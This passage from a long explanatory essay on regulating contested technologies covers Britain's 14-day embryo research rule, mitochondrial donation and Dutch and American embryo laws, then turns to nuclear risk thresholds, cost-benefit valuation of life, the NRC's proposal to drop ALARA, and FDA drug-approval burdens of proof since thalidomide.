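Parliament had already decided how the law should treat the embryos, so the committee only had to decide whether this project met the tests. Nobody asked at any stage whether the embryos were persons. The HFEA's licensing decisions depend on Parliament's moral judgment, which the HFEA cannot change.

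### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. This DNA passes from mother to child, and faults in it can cause severe, sometimes fatal disease. In the method used in Newcastle, doctors fertilise one of the mother's eggs and one from a healthy donor. They remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's fertilised egg and transfer in the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg. The child inherits nearly all its genes from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor. The method destroys one fertilised egg for each one it repairs, and daughters can pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children.

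The law did not allow clinics to implant such embryos, but a 2008 amendment let ministers permit it for mitochondrial disease if both Houses of Parliament agreed. The HFEA convened scientists to review the method's safety, and in 2012 and 2013 it ran a public consultation with workshops, a representative survey and an open questionnaire. It reported general support, although people who chose to answer the questionnaire were more hostile than those in the survey. In February 2015 the Commons approved the change by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48, making Britain the first country to allow the treatment.

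The HFEA waited for more laboratory evidence and licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017. A committee has to approve every patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight babies. The babies were healthy, though some had inherited some of their mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA, up to 16% of the total in their blood. That is below the level that usually causes disease, but nobody knows yet how the children will fare as adults.

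In this case the system worked much as its designers intended. Parliament changed the moral limit, and the HFEA decided who could be treated. But the public did not learn of any births until 2023, after *The Guardian* made a freedom of information request.

Cavaliere objects to the reasoning behind the change. Supporters argued that the treatment would be beneficial and that doctors could now provide it. She points out that scientists use the same two arguments for growing embryos beyond 14 days. Those arguments would equally support the next extension, so they provide no natural stopping point.

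### Reaching the limit

Until 2016, scientists could keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days. That year, teams in Britain and the United States reported growing them for 12 or 13 days. Chan notes that both teams stopped because of the 14-day rule.

Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) argue for doubling the limit in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* Between days 14 and 28, an embryo forms its first tissues and the beginnings of its organs, and scientists know little about how. Studying this period might help explain miscarriages and birth defects and make IVF safer. They also argue that an embryo can't feel pain at 28 days because it has no working neural connections. Another reason for choosing 28 days is that researchers can study later stages in tissue from terminated pregnancies.

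In November 2024 the HFEA recommended a 28-day limit to the government. It can't make the change itself, because the Act sets the limit. A regulator may favor looser rules because it has learned from experience or because it has become too close to the researchers, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which.

There is some evidence of public support. In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a British group of embryo researchers, commissioned a dialogue in which 70 members of the public spent several sessions with scientists and ethicists. Participants were broadly willing to reconsider the limit if the medical benefits were clear and regulation stayed strict. Some worried that the research might lead to designer babies or babies grown in laboratories. A dialogue this small can show which reasons people find persuasive after discussion, but not how the country would vote. The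 initiative also stood to gain from a longer limit.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, is running a larger review of the 14-day rule for embryo research. The review is funded by Wellcome, a medical research charity, and covers the science, ethics, public views and policy options. For its *Public dialogue*, the council wrote nine fictional conversations about three possible futures for the rule. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and what their Christian faith requires. In *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the council set out the ethical arguments without choosing between them and promised a final report in mid-2026. That report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

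Scientists can now study early development without using embryos in the legal sense, by growing stem cells into structures that resemble them. In 2023 researchers described models that looked in many respects like embryos about 14 days old. No egg is fertilised, so there is no first day to count from, and the Act's limit does not clearly apply. As Chan points out, the obvious way to test whether a model could become a human being is to let it develop, but a limit would forbid that.

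British researchers and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with fertility and genetics, responded with a voluntary code of practice. The Trust reported that the Nuffield Council wants voluntary guidance to be followed by legislation that distinguishes embryo models from embryos and prevents anyone from putting a model into a womb. Scientists have developed techniques that British law did not clearly cover before, and may do so again. In 2001 a court ruled that embryos made by cloning fell outside the 1990 Act because its definition of an embryo referred to fertilisation. Parliament hurriedly banned the implanting of cloned embryos, and higher courts later reversed the ruling.

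### A good compromise or an idle rule?

The 14-day rule has lasted for more than thirty years in Britain, and over a dozen countries have put it into law. It may have lasted because the committee found a good compromise, or because it was easy to keep. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics observed after the 2016 experiments that for more than 25 years scientists had no prospect of sustaining an embryo past the limit. They therefore gave up nothing by promising to stop at day 14, and some began asking for a longer limit as soon as they could use one.

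Chan favours a version of the first explanation. She thinks the exact day mattered less than having some limit, chosen through moral deliberation and backed by inspection and criminal penalties. With that system in place, Britain dealt with later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, relatively smoothly.

The years since 2016 are a better test than the decades before, because the rule now stops experiments that scientists want to do. It has held so far, but ten years is not very long, and most of the pressure has been in one direction. The American team kept to 14 days although no federal law required it, and British scientists who want longer have asked Parliament to change the law. Rawls's test for a truce is what each side would do with more power, and here the result is mixed. Scientists gained the power to go further and asked for new terms, but they kept to the old ones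 while they waited.

Scientists probably left the 14-day limit alone until 2016 because they had no way to break it. That doesn't explain why the licensing system survived, since it restricted them from the start. Even to study a three-day-old embryo, a researcher needed a lawful purpose, the donors' consent and a reason why the research couldn't be done without embryos.

### The Netherlands and the United States

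The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 allowed research on embryos left over from IVF but temporarily banned creating embryos for research. According to a memorandum published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, the ban stayed for more than twenty years, although three official evaluations recommended lifting it. Scientists complained that spare IVF embryos were too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation.

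The Dutch lower house voted 90 to 59 in December 2025 to lift the ban on creating human embryos for research, and the Senate agreed by 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026, according to EFE's *Países Bajos aprueba la creación de embriones humanos para la investigación científica* (2026). Researchers may keep the new embryos for at most 14 days and may not implant them, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The law also permits creating embryos as a source of stem cells for transplants, according to *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026). It will take effect on a date set by royal decree.

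A central committee must approve each project. Eerste Kamer's *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet* (2025), the text sent to the Senate, requires researchers to show that the project's importance outweighs the use of human embryos, and that they could not reach the same goal with fewer embryos or by growing them for less time. If they want to create embryos, the committee must also find that the aim and methods are reasonably proportionate to the objections to creating them. Breaking the law's main bans can bring up to two years in prison.

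The committee must weigh a moral objection against a scientific benefit in each case, but the proportion test does not specify how much weight to give the objection. HFEA committees mostly avoid that task because Parliament did the weighing in advance. Dutch committee members will have trouble applying the same test if some consider the objection baseless and others consider it overwhelming, and a majority of three in the Senate suggests that both views are common in the country.

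In 1979, five years before Warnock reported, a US federal Ethics Advisory Board cautiously supported embryo research and became the first to propose a 14-day limit. Kheriaty and the law professor Carter Snead recount in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that the board's charter expired before it had approved any projects. Federal rules still required the board's approval, so the government could not fund such research until 1993, when Congress dropped the requirement.

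Congress then deliberately blocked federal funding through the Dickey Amendment, a spending-bill clause it has renewed every year since 1996. The clause bars federal funds for creating embryos for research or for research that destroys them. After scientists derived stem cells from human embryos in 1998, government lawyers decided that the clause did not cover later work on such cells if someone else had paid to destroy the embryos. President George W. Bush limited funding in 2001 to cell lines that already existed, and President Obama removed that restriction in 2009.

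The amendment restricts only federal funding. A company or a privately funded university laboratory can create embryos, experiment on them and destroy them without a federal licence. Some states forbid this, while others, such as California, have paid for embryo research themselves. In much of the country, the 14-day limit rests on professional guidelines. American opponents of embryo research won a spending ban that British opponents never did, but embryos in a private American laboratory have less legal protection than those in a British one.

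### If the embryo is a person

People who reject all embryo research can fairly say that the 14-day rule gives them very little. If an embryo is a human being with full rights, a law that lets scientists destroy it before a certain age violates those rights completely. The Dutch parties ChristenUnie and SGP opposed their country's bill as a violation of the sanctity of life (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). Other opponents argue, without appealing to religion, that an embryo's potential to become a fully developed person is enough reason to protect it.

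They also reject the biological case for the 14-day limit. The American philosophers Patrick Lee and Robert George point out that a flatworm cut in two can become two flatworms, though it was plainly one individual before. So even if an embryo can still twin on day 10, it may already be an individual. This is a good reply to the argument from twinning, but it doesn't establish that the individual, if there is one, has a person's rights.

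Appleby and Bredenoord argue that research embryos have no potential for personhood, because scientists will destroy them anyway, so waiting until day 28 makes nothing worse. An opponent will find this circular. The embryo lacks a future only because someone has decided to destroy it, and she objects to that decision.

Many opponents also predicted in the 1980s that one permission would lead to another. Britain has since allowed stem cell research on embryos, cloned embryos for research, embryos that mix human and animal material, and mitochondrial donation, and its regulator now wants a 28-day limit. Ilse Bezaan, a senator for the far-right PVV, gave a similar warning in the Dutch debate, calling the bill morally reprehensible and saying that good alternatives existed. Chan replies that moving a limit after careful thought doesn't show that a society has lost control, and she compares such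 changes to the steps by which women won the vote. Her reply will satisfy people who think each step was an improvement, but opponents feared that most people would gradually come to hold that view.

Sunstein hoped that narrow decisions would make losing easier to bear. That seems unlikely with embryo research, since an opponent who believes that laboratories are killing people won't be consoled by the modest grounds on which Parliament allowed it. More practically, the 1990 Act lets her refuse to take part in any work it covers. She can also keep asking Parliament to repeal the Act, although her taxes still help to pay for the research.

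## How safe is safe enough, and who sets the number?

The Warnock Committee expressed its compromise as a number of days, but regulators of dangerous machinery more often set limits in terms of deaths. Any reactor could have a serious accident, so a government that permits reactors has accepted some chance of killing people, whether or not officials say how large that chance is. Officials can state it openly by setting a risk threshold. This is a number, such as a yearly probability of death, that regulators use to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

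### What people already put up with

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for the number in accident statistics. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science* in 1969, he assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a tolerable balance between the risks and benefits of older technologies. If so, an analyst could infer which risks people accept from the ones they already live with. Starr divided the deaths from each activity by the hours of exposure, and estimated the benefit from what people spent on the activity or what it added to their incomes. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity supply. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the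 benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

Starr's approach assumes that people who put up with a risk accept it. But a family downwind of a coal plant may not know about the danger, or may be unable to afford to move. Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how they handled the figures. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported a survey of 76 people in Oregon about thirty activities and technologies. The respondents would tolerate more risk for more benefit, as Starr had found, but they thought most of the items were too risky as they stood. That counts against his assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. His distinction between chosen and imposed risks has held up better.

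### The American safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the American public, and Congress left it to the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to decide what that means. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of nuclear reactors until the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions about accidents and on several layers of protection. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its thinking about how safe reactors should be.

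Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, proposed an upper limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, because people accept risks of that size in everyday life. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) compared about 90 proposals. Some differed by factors of ten or a hundred on equally plausible grounds. Others gave the same number for quite different reasons, so people can evidently agree on a number, as they can on a law, without agreeing on why. Solomon and Nelson then built their own criterion by grouping the proposals they judged best and taking the range, a method they called highly subjective.

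The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in August 1986, two of them qualitative. The first is that nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

Two numerical objectives define "significant." For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC worked from annual background rates of roughly 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 Americans and 2 cancer deaths per 1,000.

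| Cause of death | Background risk per year | 0.1% of that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it. They added that a larger share would not necessarily be significant. Reactor science gives no reason to prefer 0.1% to 1% or 0.01%. A few appointed commissioners set the figure after two workshops, public comment and a two-year trial, and Congress never voted on it.

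Because the goal is tied to the risk of other accidents, reactors could be allowed to pose more risk when other accidents kill more people. In 2023, accidents killed about 220,000 Americans, or nearly 7 per 10,000, and many of those deaths were from drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated the goal with that rate, it would allow reactors about a third more risk, although their neighbours would have no new reason to accept it.

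The objectives also leave out much of what people in Niigata are arguing about. They cover the risk to an average individual, so a plant beside a city can score the same as one in a desert. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer in its 1980 proposal but suggested no goal for either. An accident like the one at Fukushima, which drove people from their homes but caused almost no radiation deaths, would barely count under the objectives.

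### From a death rate to a working target

Engineers have to calculate a risk of 1 in 2 million because nobody can observe it. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 50 attempts, and one outage in ten lasts long enough to damage the core if both generators fail. If the generators fail independently, the yearly probability of core damage from this cause is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500,000. The engineers do this for every sequence of failures they can think of and add up the results.

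The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If a flood or a shared fault makes both fail together once in 100 attempts, the probability of the same sequence is 25 times higher, at 1 in 20,000. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami disabled the backup generators of several reactors at once.

Since the health objectives require a further calculation about weather, wind and evacuation, NRC staff mostly use two simpler targets. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large release of radioactive material before neighbours can get away should happen less than once in 100,000. An NRC study published in 2007 tested both targets against the health objectives with pessimistic assumptions:

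- After a large early release, a person within a mile has about a 3% chance of prompt death. Multiplying by 1 in 100,000 gives 3 in 10 million a year, just inside the objective of 5 in 10 million.
- After core damage, a person within ten miles has about a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer. Multiplying by 1 in 10,000 gives 4 in 10 million, one-fifth of the cancer objective.

The advisory committee had already proposed the same core-damage target in 1980, so the figure did not really come from this arithmetic. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2000), then the NRC's senior staff official, advised the commissioners against making the target a fundamental goal. He warned that it could be stricter than the health objectives for most plants and so create a new standard by default.

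If each of the 94 or so American reactors exactly met the core-damage target, one would suffer severe damage about once a century. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores, about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This check is crude because the designs differ and operators made changes after each accident, but it gives little reason to think the calculations are too pessimistic.

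The calculations are also very uncertain. Solomon and Nelson report that the Reactor Safety Study's best estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but that the figure at 95% confidence was one in 2,500. The target of one in 10,000 lies between the two, so whether a reactor meets it depends on how cautious an estimate the reader uses. The NRC responded by using the goals mainly to judge its regulations, and not as the sole basis for licensing a plant. Travers describes them as something to strive for, not as limits.

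### Britain's three bands

British regulators set a limit on risk. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988. It later applied the scheme in that document to other industries.

| Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
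| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Keep up ordinary precautions |

A "tolerable" risk here, unlike an "acceptable" one, is a risk people live with in return for some benefit, on condition that somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who have some choice about their jobs and are paid for them. This follows Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks, although his data suggested a factor of a thousand.

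"Reasonably practicable" comes from workplace safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a barrier costs £3 million and would prevent one expected death, which British officials value at a little over £2 million. The barrier would fail a plain comparison of cost and benefit, but the operator would still have to build it if "grossly disproportionate" means at least twice the benefit. British guidance has suggested multiples from about two for small risks up to ten for large ones, but the courts have never fixed a figure.

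The NRC's advisory committee proposed three similar bands in 1998. Travers replied that the rules on modifying existing plants already created them. The NRC must order any change needed for adequate protection, regardless of cost. It may generally require other changes only if the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost. The agency has never put a number on "adequate protection", so the top American band has no fixed boundary.

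### The price of a small risk

Anyone working in the middle band has to decide how much safety is worth, and cost-benefit analysis expresses that worth in money. Suppose a new filter would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 2 million people. It would prevent an average of 20 deaths a year, though nobody can know whose. If preventing one death is valued at $10 million, the yearly benefit is $200 million, so the filter passes if it costs $150 million a year but fails if it costs $250 million. At $13 million per death, it would pass at either cost.

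The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, not what anybody would pay to escape certain death. Economists derive it from what people pay, or demand, for small changes in risk, mostly by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. If workers require an extra $100 a year to accept an additional 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death, then 100,000 such workers together receive $10 million a year for a risk that kills one of them on average.

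American agencies use somewhat higher figures now. The Department of Transportation's value for 2024 was $13.7 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts from $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or well over $11 million after inflation. The NRC also puts a dollar value on avoiding radiation exposure, which it measures in rem. A whole-body CT scan delivers about one rem. In its 2022 guidance, the NRC valued a statistical life at $9 million in 2014 prices and put the risk of fatal cancer at about 5.8 in 10,000 per rem. Sparing one person one rem is therefore worth about $5,200, compared with the $1,000 that the NRC adopted for trial use in 1983.

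Analysts also have to decide how much weight to give deaths that are decades away, such as those from slow-developing cancers. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his budget office to withdraw its 2023 guidance, which had set a discount rate of 2% a year, and to restore the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. A benefit of $200 million thirty years from now is worth about $110 million today at a rate of 2%, while the same benefit is worth about $26 million at 7%.

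The EPA made a larger change in a January 2026 rule on gas turbines. It stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public false precision. The uncertainty is real, but giving a range would have been more honest than leaving the benefits out. Omitting them has the same effect on the total as valuing them at zero, a precise figure that is almost certainly wrong.

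### Dread, consent and fairness

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) challenged the idea that deaths are the right measure of risk. He described surveys in which League of Women Voters members and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' answers closely followed estimates of yearly deaths. Other people also gave weight to whether a technology was new or poorly understood, and to a group of qualities that Slovic called dread, which included a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. He concluded that the public made some factual errors but had a richer idea of risk than the experts.

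Sunstein is more sceptical of public fear. He argues that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind and overlook the risks of the alternatives, so fear of reactors may lead to more deaths from coal smoke. Both can be right about different parts of the same fear. Better information should reassure someone who believes Fukushima's radiation killed thousands, but not someone who objects to bearing a risk for Tokyo's benefit.

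A threshold can account for some of these concerns. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested counting early deaths in large accidents more heavily, by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people at once would then count as about 4,000 deaths. Solomon and Nelson opposed such weights because they would count the indirect harms of a disaster, such as evacuation, twice if an analyst had already included them. The NRC's final goals have no such weight.

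Cost-benefit analysis has more trouble with fairness. The filter prevented 20 deaths by removing a tiny risk from each of 2 million people. A different measure might remove a yearly risk of 1 in 100 from each of 2,000 villagers. It would also prevent 20 expected deaths and be worth the same $200 million, yet many people would think the villagers have the stronger claim. The British system gives them priority, because a risk of 1 in 100 is far above its limit for any individual. Limiting individual risk protects the worst-off, roughly as Rawls wanted, while comparing costs and benefits below that limit is closer to what a utilitarian wants. Combining them is a fairly good compromise between the two theories, though somebody still has to decide where to set the limit.

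Consent is harder to build into the method. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to some risk, even if he had few alternatives. The resident of Kashiwazaki never agreed to be exposed at that price, and she may receive nothing. In *Valuing Life* (2014), Sunstein accepts that the method works best when the people protected also bear the cost. He thinks the analysis may not decide the question when others pay, or when the victims are poor and could pay little for their own safety. Externalities are often such cases.

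Despite these problems, Sunstein argues in "Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis" (2000) that people with different theories can all accept cost-benefit analysis, as another incompletely theorized agreement. A utilitarian wants to know whether a rule does more good than harm. Someone who distrusts lobbyists wants officials to publish reasons that outsiders can check, while someone who worries about public panics wants a pause to look at the figures. They can all support the analysis without believing that $10 million is the true worth of a life.

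Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling reject this in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that putting a monetary value on health and nature distorts what people value about them, and that technical calculations shut ordinary citizens out of moral choices. Defenders reply that regulators make the trade-off even when they refuse to name a price, and that stating the figure makes it easier to challenge. For example, a regulator that rejects a $250 million filter has valued the 20 lives it would save at less than that.

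That seems right, but it supports a requirement to publish the analysis more than a duty to follow it. People who think a village and an electricity bill can't be measured on the same scale can still treat the calculations as evidence without letting them settle the decision. The dispute over the EPA's turbine rule also suggests that people can agree on the method and still disagree about its inputs.

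### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

Since the 1970s, American radiation rules have set dose limits and also required companies to keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty that resembles the British one. The annual limit is 5 rem for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed keeping the dose limits and abolishing the ALARA duty, as part of a wider overhaul that President Trump had ordered in May 2025.

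The order told the NRC to reconsider the scientific model behind ALARA, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Under this model, called linear no-threshold, cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is entirely safe. The NRC kept the model because it found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is harmless, and it argued that the problem was how regulators had applied the model. The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" in which precautions such as monitoring and training begin when expected doses exceed set percentages of the dose limits, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

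NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Nobody would know whether that meant 50 or 25. He said the uncertainty was holding up designers of small reactors, which the country needs to power data centres and for other uses. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, said ALARA had been a fair idea but had forced companies into ever stricter measures. Reducing radiation can also create other dangers. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, pointed out that a worker in full protective gear moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress that does more harm than a low dose would.

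Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that ALARA already allows such trade-offs and has kept doses very low. He wants the NRC to improve it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency to clarify "reasonably" and keep the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026). The NRC could have done that using its existing figure of $5,200 per rem avoided, which would let a company calculate whether a thicker wall was worth building.

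The NRC's own figures also show how far ALARA has kept risks below what the dose limits allow. At 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 people per rem, someone who received the full public limit of 0.1 rem in a year would have a risk of about 1 in 17,000 from that year's exposure, roughly thirty times the cancer objective of 1986. For a worker at the 5-rem limit, the risk from each year's exposure is about 1 in 350. Real doses are far lower, and the NRC expects them to stay that way, partly because working in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. It may well be right about existing plants, whose equipment and working practices developed under ALARA. Designers of new reactors have yet to choose theirs, and Nieh expects the change to matter most for them.

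Higley raised a related concern about the NRC's 5-rem limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2 rem a year. The NRC had earlier decided not to adopt that figure, partly because American workers were already receiving less. If ALARA is one reason their doses were that low, removing it weakens the case for the higher limit.

Some permitted doses would rise. Companies could ask to expose a worker to 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stayed within 25 rem, which is the same average as before. A standard for radioactive emissions would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem), calculated for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary. At a public meeting, an NRC official said the new figure was a threshold for reporting emissions and that companies would still have to monitor them down to zero, according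 to ASNT (2026), a society for specialists in industrial testing.

Public comment closed on 31 August, after the NRC refused requests for more time. Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The agency has since completed other parts of the overhaul, including new hearing procedures published in November. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule.

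## Who must prove what before a technology is allowed?

A safety threshold is of little use unless someone has to show that a product meets it. The burden of proof determines who must show that a product is safe or harmful, and to what standard, before a decision is made. When the evidence about a chemical is unclear, a company can sell it if officials must prove it dangerous, but not if the company must prove it safe.

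Officials can err by allowing a harmful technology or by blocking a useful one. With a given amount of evidence, they can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. Assigning the burden of proof therefore means choosing which mistake to risk more often, and people who agree about the evidence may still disagree about that choice.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

A 1938 law required American companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, or 180 at most, the company could start selling. In 1960 an application for the sedative thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the company kept sending what it believed was proof of safety, and Kelsey kept insisting on reliable evidence. About a year later,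 researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide deformed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 624 of the patients were pregnant, and ten babies were born with deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

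Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to submit their plans for human tests to the FDA, which could stop the tests, and researchers had to obtain consent. The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies had to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains.

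Thalidomide would probably have met the new requirement for proof of efficacy, since it helped people sleep. That requirement came from an earlier Senate inquiry into companies that charged high prices for drugs of doubtful value. The thalidomide scandal gave the bill the support it had lacked.

### What the proof cost

The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what patients lost as a result. He found that companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A model he fitted to the earlier years, using the growth of prescriptions and of spending on doctors, predicted about 41 a year for the later period. He blamed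 the 1962 drug law for the whole difference.

Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law had saved patients very little waste while depriving them of good drugs, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing many worthless drugs before the law, they would have abandoned them with experience, but new drugs kept nearly the same market share four years after launch.

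At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman later pointed to an unpublished version of the agency's list that showed a decline. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that many doctors prescribe badly, so sales do not prove that a drug is good. Nelson's objection is more damaging than the FDA's, because Peltzman's method relies on doctors learning from experience, and a doctor who sees a patient recover often can't tell whether the drug was responsible.

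Peltzman had also attributed to regulation everything his model couldn't explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), used Britain as a comparison because its rules had changed much less. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something besides the American law was evidently making drugs harder to find. After allowing for the British decline, they estimated that the law had at least doubled the cost of a new drug. Peltzman seems to have been right that regulation hindered innovation, but he seems to have overestimated how much.

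His 1973 article left out drug safety. In related work he compared the harm from occasional disasters with the harm from delaying new drugs, and suggested that Americans would be better off accepting more risk of another disaster like thalidomide. Better data would not have settled his disagreement with an FDA witness, who answered that he did not know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs.

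Peltzman mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, when Nelson challenged him to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. British doctors soon found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. But the FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and a senior official conceded in 1974 that Americans were going without some useful medicines.

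### Patients who could not wait

Seidman thought Congress cared more about the approval of harmful drugs than about the failure to approve useful ones because of who could testify. The parents of a child deformed by a drug can appear at a hearing, while the family of someone who died because a drug was not approved may never know that was the reason. The FDA's commissioner said in 1974 that he could find no hearing in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

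AIDS changed this because the people waiting for treatment knew who they were. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters. The group wanted faster drug approval and an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo, but it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025).

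The FDA credits the protest with pushing it towards accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992. This lets a company win approval with an early sign of benefit, such as a higher count of immune cells, before showing that patients live longer. The parallel track, also introduced in 1992, let people with HIV take certain experimental drugs if they had no satisfactory alternative and could not join a trial. About 12,000 people received stavudine this way before its approval in 1994, according to *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the activists' reforms with cutting approval times by two years or more.

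Early signs that a drug works can mislead. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, people with HIV who took the drug AZT before they had symptoms had more immune cells than those who waited, but did not live longer. Researchers learned this only because patients had joined a controlled trial. The parallel track excluded people who were eligible for trials, partly to protect those trials. *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* objects that such rules hold treatment back from today's patients for the sake of future ones, and argues for wider access in a pandemic.

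### Should the standard depend on the disease?

An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The agency approved it in 2006 for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. The lawyer's remark suggests that officials should demand less proof when the disease is worse, and three researchers have tried to calculate how much less.

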